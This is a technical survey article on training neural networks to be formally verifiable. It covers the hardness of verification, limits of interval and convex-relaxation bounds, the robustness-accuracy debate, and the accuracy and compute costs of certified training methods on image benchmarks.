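# The Measured Accuracy and Compute Cost of Training Neural Networks to Be Verifiable

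## What verification-friendly training is and how its cost is counted

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody thought to test. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. On an ordinary network, the search is slow and often fails.

In verification-friendly training, developers restrict a network during training so that proving properties of it afterwards takes less computation. They may limit its weights to a few values, set most of the weights to zero, build it only from piecewise-linear operations, or train it on a loss computed from provable bounds. Each restriction narrows what the network can compute or what training can find, so it may reduce accuracy, increase computing time, or both. Researchers have to measure how large these effects are, whether they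 have shrunk since 2018, and how they change with model size.

A property can be proved only if it is stated precisely, and most tasks have no precise definition of correct behaviour. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Verifiers therefore check narrower properties, such as whether a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. The most studied property is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged.

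### Verification queries and explanation queries

A verification query is the question of whether the output of a network f has a given property for every input x in a set X. For example, X might contain every image made by changing the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28-pixel photograph of a handwritten 7 by at most ε, and the property might be that the network labels the image a 7. These images form a box in 784 dimensions, and the perturbation radius ε is half the box's width in each dimension. The box has 2^784 corners, too many to check one by one. In practice, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input in X for which the property fails. They prove the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

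An explanation query finds which parts of an input are enough to determine a model's output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a subset of the input's features that determines the output whatever values the other features take. Suppose a lending model takes ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant and outputs a refusal. Two of those facts are a sufficient reason if the output is still a refusal for all 256 combinations of the other eight. Smaller reasons are more informative, so the usual goal is to find the smallest. Checking a proposed reason is itself a verification query over a box of inputs, in which the features in the reason stay fixed and the others range over all their possible values.

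### Why these questions are hard

Most networks that verifiers handle use the ReLU activation. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. If the on-or-off state of every neuron is known, the network becomes a linear function and the query becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n neurons have 2^n possible patterns. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses this reduction to a linear program to place the search for counterexamples in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. The search takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound.

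They also proved the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything else in that class. Their proof translates logic puzzles into networks. Take a formula with n true-or-false variables, made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must hold. The network receives one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its single hidden layer supplies two sums:

- The first adds ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) over all inputs x. Each term is the distance of x from ½, so the sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1.
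- The second adds a penalty for each clause, which the output layer subtracts. For "A or B or not C" the penalty is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). With inputs of 0 or 1 it equals 1 when all three parts are false, and 0 as soon as one is true.

So the output can equal n/2 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists widely believe is impossible.

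This difficulty remains even when the network is simple. The construction above uses only one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard when weights and biases can take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, small weights and only a constant number of non-zero weights per neuron. They also studied the brute-force method, which goes through every region of the input space on which the network is linear. With 10 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, there can be more than ten trillion such regions. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, no algorithm scales essentially better than brute force as the number of inputs grows.

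*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows mathematically that verification remains hard after a small random error is added to every weight and bias. Under another standard assumption, no verifier that always answers correctly can run in polynomial expected time on every network perturbed in this way. The difficulty therefore does not come only from exact coincidences among the weights that a little noise would destroy.

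Explanation queries are harder still. For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding a smallest sufficient reason is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Roughly, a program must guess a set of features and then solve a full verification problem to check the guess. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) counts the verifier calls this takes for additive models, which sum the outputs of small subnetworks. The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of features if each subnetwork takes a single feature as input, but it grows exponentially in the worst case if subnetworks can take even a few features together.

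All of these theorems concern worst cases, meaning networks that an adversary chooses to be difficult. Soltanalian states that the result does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Ternary weights, for example, don't guarantee quick proofs, but proofs may still be quick on the ternary networks that training produces. Froese and colleagues name training methods and special architectures as possible ways around the hardness.

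### What each restriction takes off the verifier

Limiting the weights to a few values simplifies the arithmetic. A binarized network uses two values, usually −1 and +1, and ternary weights add zero. In the strict binarized form, the activations also take two values, so each neuron only counts how many of its inputs match its weights. A solver for logical formulas can represent that count exactly, without rounding, but it may still have to search exponentially many combinations.

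Setting most weights to zero makes each neuron depend on few others, so the verifier has a smaller system of constraints to solve. Each neuron's sum also has fewer uncertain terms, so the range of values the neuron can take over the box tends to be narrower. Neurons that lose all their incoming weights become constants and drop out of the problem.

A network that uses only piecewise-linear operations, such as ReLU, is exactly linear on each of finitely many regions, so a verifier can in principle check every region and finish. The smooth, S-shaped activations sigmoid and tanh offer no such guarantee. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm able to settle every query about networks that may use both activations exists only if a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski in the 1950s has a positive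 answer. That problem was still open when they wrote.

Certified training changes a network's weights but not its operations, using a loss that reflects a provable limit on how badly the network could do anywhere in the box. A related approach fixes a Lipschitz bound, a proven limit on how far the output can move per unit of change in the input. Certified training can leave fewer unstable neurons, which can be either on or off within the box and may force a verifier to split the problem into cases. These neurons can make one network much harder to verify than another that gives identical answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Relusplitter that makes proofs harder by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes.

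### Interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the simplest provable bounds. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) illustrate it in *CTBENCH* with a one-neuron network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that y is never negative.

| Step | Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
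|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ | −1 + (−1) = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 4 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | max(0, −2) = 0 | max(0, 2) = 2 |
| 5 | y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The limits swap in the last line because subtracting the largest value gives the smallest result. The lower limit for y is 0, so a few additions have completed a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

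The limits are exact here, but they are often too wide because the method treats quantities as independent when they are not. For example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range 0 to 1 and the sum the range 0 to 2, so it cannot prove that y ≤ 1. Both neurons are unstable on this box. Splitting the box at zero makes the proof possible. The second term is always 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and the first is always 0 when x is between −1 and 0, so interval arithmetic gives the sum the range 0 to 1 in each half.

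The two main kinds of verifier differ in whether they make that split. An incomplete verifier computes bounds once and returns "unknown" if they are too loose. A complete verifier keeps splitting, or solves an exact system of constraints, and given enough time it always finds a proof or a counterexample. The compute it needs grows exponentially because of the extra cases.

### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

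Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the label. For images, researchers usually measure ε per pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) and write it as a fraction of the brightness scale, so 8/255 means that each pixel can change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and white. Some methods use Euclidean distance (ℓ2) instead, and equal values of ε in the two norms are not comparable.

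Certified accuracy has to require both a correct prediction and a certificate, because a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network that is confidently wrong about an image can hold a valid certificate that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The paper also distinguishes being robust from being certifiable. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attack has perturbed, can make the network hard to fool and still leave no practical way to prove it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robustness, and it can rise when someone runs a better verifier on the same network.

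Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run. In the annual verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". Even a complete verifier returns no answer if it reaches the time limit, and an image without a proof counts as uncertified. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost and correct for start-up time. Research papers have no common rule for this, so a certified accuracy means little unless the verifier and time limit are reported with it.

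### Five ways to state the price

Researchers report the cost of a restriction in several quantities that are easy to confuse. The same-network gap is the accuracy an architecture loses when it is trained with the restriction instead of without it. The best-model gap is the difference in accuracy between the restricted network and the best unrestricted model for the task. Extra training compute is the ratio of compute used in restricted training to compute used in ordinary training, measured in processor hours or arithmetic operations. Verification time is how long the proofs take, per input or for a whole test set, and is reported along with the share of inputs on which the verifier reaches no result. The last quantity is the number of extra parameters a restricted model needs to match an unrestricted one.

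An invented example shows how far these can diverge.

| Model (invented figures) | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 2 million | 90% | 1 hour |
| Same network, restricted training | 2 million | 88% | 6 hours |
| Wider network, restricted training | 8 million | 90% | 20 hours |
| Best unrestricted model | 600 million | 99% | 5,000 hours |

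The restricted small network has a same-network gap of 2 percentage points and a best-model gap of 11. Restricted training took six times as long as ordinary training, and a restricted network needed four times as many parameters to match the ordinary small network's accuracy. A paper could truthfully report an accuracy loss of 2 points from restricting the network, or of 11 points from using a verifiable model instead of the best model.

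The 2-point gap measures the effect of the restriction alone, while the 11-point gap also includes every other difference between the models. The main one is size, since developers may have kept the restricted network small only because verifiers cannot handle a large one. The 11-point gap is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to replace a working system with a verifiable one. The 2-point gap is an underestimate if the ordinary small network was poorly tuned. If better tuning would have brought that network to 93%, the true gap was 5 points.

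Equal drops in accuracy can also increase errors by different proportions. A drop from 90% to 88% raises the number of errors by a fifth, while a drop from 99% to 97% triples it. The gap between one network's certified accuracy and another's clean accuracy is a different quantity, because it reflects both the accuracy lost to the restriction and the difficulty of resisting perturbations.

Theorems can set limits that no training method will beat. Same-network comparisons isolate the effect of a single restriction, and retuning studies help show whether a gain comes from a better method or from better-chosen settings. Solver experiments measure how long proofs take, component swaps measure the penalty for replacing one operation, and scaling series show how a gap changes as models grow.

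## Theoretical limits on accuracy under provable bounds

In 2019, the network with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) at a radius of 8/255 labelled 49% of unmodified test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) cited these figures in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* and asked whether certified training faces a fundamental limit.

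The accuracy of provably robust networks could have a theoretical limit for two reasons. Provable bounds might be loose on every network that classifies accurately, or the task itself might make robustness and accuracy incompatible, regardless of the verifier. If neither is true, accurate and provably robust networks exist, and accuracy is lost because training fails to find them.

### How intervals lose information

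The larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), equals x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output. Interval arithmetic gives x₂ − x₁ the range −1 to 1 and its ReLU the range 0 to 1, so adding x₁ gives 0 to 2. An output of 2 would require x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, but x₂ is at most 1. As in the absolute-value example, the bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same input, here x₁.

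Convex relaxations preserve some of the links between terms. They replace the graph of ReLU with a convex region that contains it, so a linear program can compute the bounds. For a single neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the smallest such region is a triangle in which ReLU(z) is at least 0, at least z and at most (z + 1)/2. Setting z = x₂ − x₁ bounds the maximum, x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), by (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can reach 3/2. A multi-neuron relaxation also considers other values in the same layer, so it can use the fact that ReLU(x₂ − x₁) never exceeds 1 − x₁, which gives the exact upper bound of 1.

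The looseness of the bounds depends on both the function and how a network computes it. Baader and colleagues present two networks that compute the same ramp function. On inputs from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives one network the range 0 to 3/2 and the other the exact range, 0 to 1. The theoretical question is therefore whether every useful function has at least one network with tight bounds.

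### Networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist

Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ greater than 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are accurate to within δ on every box in that set. If f ranges from l to u over a box, the network's bounds cover everything from l + δ to u − δ and nothing outside l − δ to u + δ. A single point counts as a box, so the network also approximates f itself to within δ.

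The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each slice. Each subnetwork clips its output to the height of its slice, so the error from interval arithmetic is at most δ/2 per slice. For any box, only two slices near the bottom of the range and two near the top can contribute error, so each end of the computed interval is off by at most δ.

An accurate classifier computes its scores as a continuous function of the input, then picks the highest. So there is another network, about equally accurate, that interval arithmetic can certify nearly everywhere a complete verifier could certify the original. If training fails to find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

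The theorem gives no useful limit on how large the network must be. The subnetworks are built on a grid over the input space, and a grid with ten steps per pixel has 10^784 cells for 28-by-28-pixel images. Baader and colleagues left the required size, and the difficulty of training such a network, to future work. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) addresses approximation in the rounded arithmetic that computers use, and its proof follows intervals through each rounded addition and multiplication.

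### Limits on exact bounds

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered three data points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. They showed that there is no ReLU network, of any shape, for which interval arithmetic can prove robustness at every radius below 1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so robustness at all those radii is possible, and a network with one hidden layer can achieve it.

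The output of such a network must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it equals 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues showed that when a ReLU network takes the same value at two inputs, the interval bounds for some box strictly between those inputs include that value. The bounds around the middle point therefore include 0 at some radius below 1, and the proof of a positive label fails.

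The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the radius α is at most 1. Interval arithmetic cannot prove any such network robust on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At a radius of 0.5, the proof is impossible for nine or more points.

Tighter relaxations have limits too. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that no finite ReLU network computes the maximum of two inputs with exact triangle bounds on every box. Any network that computes the maximum has a point on the line x₁ = x₂ near which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Near that point, replacing the whole network with x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) does not loosen its bounds. After rescaling, the triangle relaxation gives that formula an upper bound of 3/2, although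 its true maximum is 1. The exact range is easy to find by hand because the maximum of two inputs never falls when an input rises, so its lowest and highest values are at the box's lower and upper corners.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extended the analysis to multi-neuron relaxations and checked their proofs by computer in Lean. They showed that every continuous piecewise-linear function on a fixed input region can be computed by some network that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction clips the network's output at the function's true minimum and maximum, so using it requires already knowing the bounds. They also proved that no such relaxation is exact on all networks. Even a relaxation that considers 99% of the layers jointly can have an arbitrarily large error on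 some network.

| Relaxation | Upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) for inputs from 0 to 1 (true value 1) | Piecewise-linear functions of one input that some network computes with exact bounds | Functions of several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | All monotone ones, but not all convex ones | Not even the maximum |
| Triangle | 3/2 | All monotone and all convex ones | Not even the maximum |
| Multi-neuron | 1 | All | All, on a fixed input region |

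### Why these theorems do not contradict one another

The existence theorem allows an error of δ, while the result about the maximum allows none. The three-point result requires proofs at every radius up to the theoretical limit.

In the three-point example, let f equal 1 at the middle point and fall linearly to −1 at each outer point, crossing 0 at −1 and 1. Within 0.99 of the middle point, f is at least 0.01. The existence theorem with δ = 0.005 then gives a network whose interval bounds are at least 0.005 there, which proves the positive label. A radius of 0.999 needs a smaller δ and hence a different network, and although some network achieves any given radius below 1, no single network achieves all of them.

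Benchmarks test one radius at a time, usually far below the limit. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other in real datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images of different classes differ by at least 0.212 of the brightness scale in some pixel. Half of that is 0.106, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031. The existence theorem therefore still applies to deep networks at these radii, so the theorem of Mirman and colleagues cannot explain why their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 60%, although Mirman and colleagues presented it as an explanation.

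Such networks exist, but they are not necessarily easy to find. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that translating arbitrary networks into a form suitable for interval analysis is NP-hard.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) proves that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy that any choice of weights can reach with it is at least as high. With a perfect optimiser, training on tighter bounds would therefore do at least as well as training on intervals, the loosest bounds in common use.

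In their experiments, however, interval training gave the highest certified accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a dense network trained on pictures of clothing, where a tighter method was 0.7 points better. In one comparison, they trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with five relaxations, using each both to train and to certify. At a radius of 0.3, interval training gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 83.7% for hBox, a strictly tighter method, and 70.2% for CROWN, which tracks linear bounds through the network.

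Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties that make a training loss hard to minimise. One is discontinuity. CROWN switches between two lower bounds for each unstable neuron, and a tiny change in a weight can trigger the switch. For example, if a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, its true minimum is 1 for every weight w from −1 to 1. CROWN's lower bound is 1 while w is at most 0, but drops to almost 0 as soon as w becomes positive. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which does not reflect this drop.

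The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 18 million for a network with four weight layers and 100 neurons per layer. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

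This explanation fits the results, but Jovanović and colleagues could not say how much each property contributes. When they modified relaxations to improve one property, another often got worse, and no modified version beat intervals. Hybrid methods that combine intervals with tighter bounds often beat intervals alone. Mao and colleagues reported in CTBENCH (2025) that intervals were still the most effective relaxation to train on, despite attempts to smooth the loss of tighter ones. At least part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from optimisation.

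### Propagation tightness

Interval bounds are easy to optimise, but they are only tight for particular patterns of weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this with propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means almost all of the computed width is overestimation.

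Suppose an input x feeds two hidden neurons with a weight of 1 each, and the output weights those neurons by 3 and −1. Without activations, the output is 3x − x = 2x. If x can move by ε in either direction, the output can move by 2ε, but IBP adds 3ε and ε to get 4ε. The propagation tightness is therefore 2ε/4ε = 0.5. If the output weights were 3 and 1, the tightness would be 1.

For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true output box extends |W₂W₁|ε to each side, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. The two agree only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. When they agree and all weights are non-zero, two outputs that respond in opposite directions to one input must do so for every input. In such a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, training can freely choose only 199 of the 10,000 signs that describe how inputs affect outputs.

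At random initialisation, tightness falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. It is about 0.056 for a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons. Mao and colleagues proved that IBP training increases tightness under conditions on the gradients. For ReLU networks, they compute tightness locally, around one input at a time. On one small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, they measured a tightness of 0.98 and a clean accuracy of 42% after IBP training, compared with 0.007 and 69% after adversarial training.

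Provable robustness does not require high tightness, though. In experiments, training on smaller boxes inside the full perturbation range sharply reduced tightness but, up to a point, raised both clean accuracy and certified accuracy under a stronger verifier. Much of the restriction on the weights therefore comes from full IBP training, and other certified methods can partly avoid it.

### Whether robustness itself costs accuracy

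*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that robustness can reduce accuracy even when it does not have to be proven. This tradeoff would also limit certified accuracy, which cannot exceed true robust accuracy.

A constructed task has two classes. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each slightly correlated with the label, and their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker can shift every feature by a small amount, which is too little to disguise the strong feature but enough to make all the weak ones correlate with the wrong label.

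A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must be right in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong feature is wrong, so when the features conflict it must usually follow the weak ones. An attacker can create the same conflict in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier then gets at least four-fifths of those cases wrong, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, a clean error rate of δ limits robust accuracy to 19δ in this task. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data does not change the limit, which follows from the task itself.

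Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes do not overlap like this. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was three to seven times the usual radius, after they removed three faulty house-number images. They then proved that if classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. It assigns each input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. A cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so no other class can come closer than the cat class.

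A Lipschitz bound does not prevent a network from drawing complicated boundaries between classes. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that for any two-class labelling in which each class is a closed set, some 1-Lipschitz function (one with a Lipschitz bound of 1) has the right sign everywhere on the data. The bound restricts how steep the function is, and dividing a score by a constant makes it less steep without moving the boundary. Ideally the score equals the distance to the boundary, and Brau and colleagues note that the certificate is then exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

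These replies show that good classifiers exist, but not that training can find them. Building Yang and colleagues' classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, whereas training uses only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists. An algorithm always learns a perfectly accurate linear classifier for these tasks, but learning the robust one takes more data. Tsipras and colleagues also anticipated the objection, writing that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from brittle features and would lose accuracy if robust training removed them.

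The experiments do not settle the dispute. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful, as expected if ordinary networks learn to use brittle features once they have enough data. Yang and colleagues found that robustly trained networks did much better on training images than on test images, and that dropout, a standard method against overfitting, narrowed the gap. This suggests better training could recover some of the lost accuracy.

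### How large a gap theory predicts

If classes lie at least twice the radius apart, the theorems allow the accuracy loss to shrink to zero, given a large enough network, enough data and successful training. If classes overlap, some loss can remain at any model size, and in Tsipras and colleagues' task it is at least four percentage points. None of these theorems gives the size of the loss for a network of fixed size trained on a fixed set of images.

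The theory is more informative about how the gap should change. Mao and colleagues' analysis implies that IBP should restrict weights more at larger radii, and that extra width should help more than extra depth. Their experimental results matched both predictions. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers, IBP-certified accuracy on the training set peaked at 7 layers. Successively widening a 7-layer network, up to 16 times its usual width, kept raising this accuracy, though by less each time.

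The distances that Yang and colleagues measured give no reason to think any of the 45-point difference in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2019 was unavoidable. But the theorems cannot show how much of that difference came from networks that were too small, too little data or poor optimisation.

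## Same-network comparisons of certified training on images

For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained one convolutional architecture in three ways: for clean accuracy alone, to resist attacks, and with six certified training methods. Comparing the results shows how much accuracy the network loses when it is made robust, and how much more it loses when that robustness is made provable.

### The worst-case loss

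For each wrong class i, let the lead dᵢ be its score minus the correct class's score. The prediction is correct when every lead is negative. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes. It shrinks as the leads become more negative.

Robust training aims to minimise the worst-case loss, the largest loss anywhere in the box of radius ε around an image. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so every method uses an estimate. Adversarial training estimates it from below. Its standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box and repeatedly adjusts each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, without leaving the box. Provable bounds estimate the worst-case loss from above.

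An invented network with two classes and one input x between −1 and 1 shows how the estimates differ. Its first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Its second layer computes u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(1 − a/2), and the lead of the wrong class is u + v − 2.5. At the unmodified input, x = 0, the lead is −1.5. The true maximum is −0.5, at x = −1, and because it is negative, the network is robust. An attack that starts left of 0 finds this maximum, but one that starts right of 0 stops at x = 1, where the lead is only −1, and underestimates the worst case.

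### IBP and CROWN-IBP

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each layer's box as a centre μ and a radius r, so its limits are μ − r and μ + r. A layer with weights W and bias c turns these into a centre of Wμ + c and a radius of |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At the output, they bound each lead directly and put the upper limits into the cross-entropy formula. In the example, a and b each range from 0 to 1, u from 0 to 2 and v from 0.5 to 1, so the interval bound on the lead is 0.5 and the proof fails.

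Their full training loss is

κ · (loss on the unmodified image) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowers κ, usually to ½, and raises ε to its target. Without this gradual start, training is unstable because the first bounds are very wide. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reduces this problem by drawing the initial weights of a neuron with n inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, so that intervals on average keep the same width from layer to layer. CTBENCH uses this initialisation for all its certified methods.

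CROWN-IBP, described by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, adds a tighter bound at the output. It first runs intervals forward through the network, then works backwards from each lead to the input, replacing unstable neurons with straight lines that bound them. In the example, u and v are both always on, so the lead equals a/2 + b − 1.5. Replacing a with its upper line (x + 1)/2 and b with (1 − x)/2 gives −0.75 − x/4, which is at most −0.5. This bound is exact because the backward pass accounts for a appearing in both u and v.

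The loss uses a weighted average of this linear bound and the interval bound. Earlier methods computed linear bounds for every layer, which could make training hundreds of times slower. On one small network, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP was eight times faster than one such method and used a quarter of the memory.

### SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP

Three later methods combine intervals with attacks. Their losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. A separate verifier provides the proofs after training.

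SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced, runs intervals on a smaller box around an attacked point. It works in three steps:

1. Run a PGD attack over the full box to find a point with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and move the point just far enough inwards that a box of this radius fits inside the full one.
3. Compute the interval loss on the small box.

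In the example, the attack finds x = −1. With λ = 0.6, the small box is centred at −0.4 and runs from −1 to 0.2. Interval arithmetic over this box gives a bound of −0.3 on the lead.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on where the small box is placed. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues certified 61.0% with the box at the attacked point, but only 27.4% with a box of the same size centred on the original image. Clean accuracy was 80.4% and 82.5%.

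*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which divides the network instead of shrinking the box. TAPS runs intervals through the first layers, then uses an attack on the remaining layers to search the resulting box of intermediate values. The attack tends to underestimate the worst case, which partly offsets the overestimate from the intervals. In the example, the first layer gives a box in which a and b both range from 0 to 1. The highest lead in this box is 0, at a = b = 1, but no real input produces that combination.

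TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class and inserts the highest lead each attack finds into the cross-entropy formula. Training the first layers also requires the derivative of the attacked point with respect to the interval limits. That derivative is not well defined, so Mao and colleagues substitute a rule that passes more of the gradient to a limit the closer the attacked value is to it. They multiply the TAPS loss by the ordinary interval loss. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

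MTL-IBP is the simplest of the three. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define its loss as

(1 − α) · (loss at the attacked point) + α · (interval loss on the full box).

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP.

| Estimate for the invented network | Highest lead of the wrong class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
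| Unmodified input | −1.5 | 0.20 |
| Successful attack (also the true worst case) | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bound only | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| SABR, λ = 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.55 |
| TAPS, before multiplying by the interval loss | 0 | 0.69 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | (average of two losses) | 0.72 |
| IBP | 0.5 | 0.97 |

Müller and colleagues attribute their gains to more precise estimates of the worst-case loss, as does the TAPS paper. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 images held out from training, using a long verifier run to approximate the true worst case. The most accurate training losses did not produce the networks with the best balance of clean and robust loss. The best networks came from losses that overestimated the worst case at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. Being able to adjust the strength of the interval term seems to matter more than the precision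 of the estimate.

### Training and certification time

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues report the compute each method needs per batch of images, along with measured times. In the table below, T is the compute needed for ordinary training on one batch, M is the number of attack steps including restarts, K is the number of classes, and t is the part of T spent on the layers that TAPS handles with intervals.

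| Method | Cost per batch | Training, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Certification, 2/255 | Training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Certification, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | (M + 1)T | 7.8 h | – | 17.8 h | – |
| IBP | 2T | 3.3 h | 36 h | 3.1 h | 5 h |
| CROWN-IBP | 4T | 7.5 h | 53 h | 5.8 h | 6 h |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | 6.7 h | 44 h | 11.4 h | 18 h |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 31 h | 31 h | 9.2 h | 11 h |
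| STAPS | as TAPS, plus (M + 1)T | 12.5 h | 83 h | 27.5 h | 12 h |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 10 h | 75 h | 6.1 h | 16 h |

Each run used a single graphics processor, but the processor model differed between radii, so hours are comparable only within a radius. The formula for CROWN-IBP assumes a later shortcut that bounds the final loss directly instead of bounding the correct class's lead over each other class.

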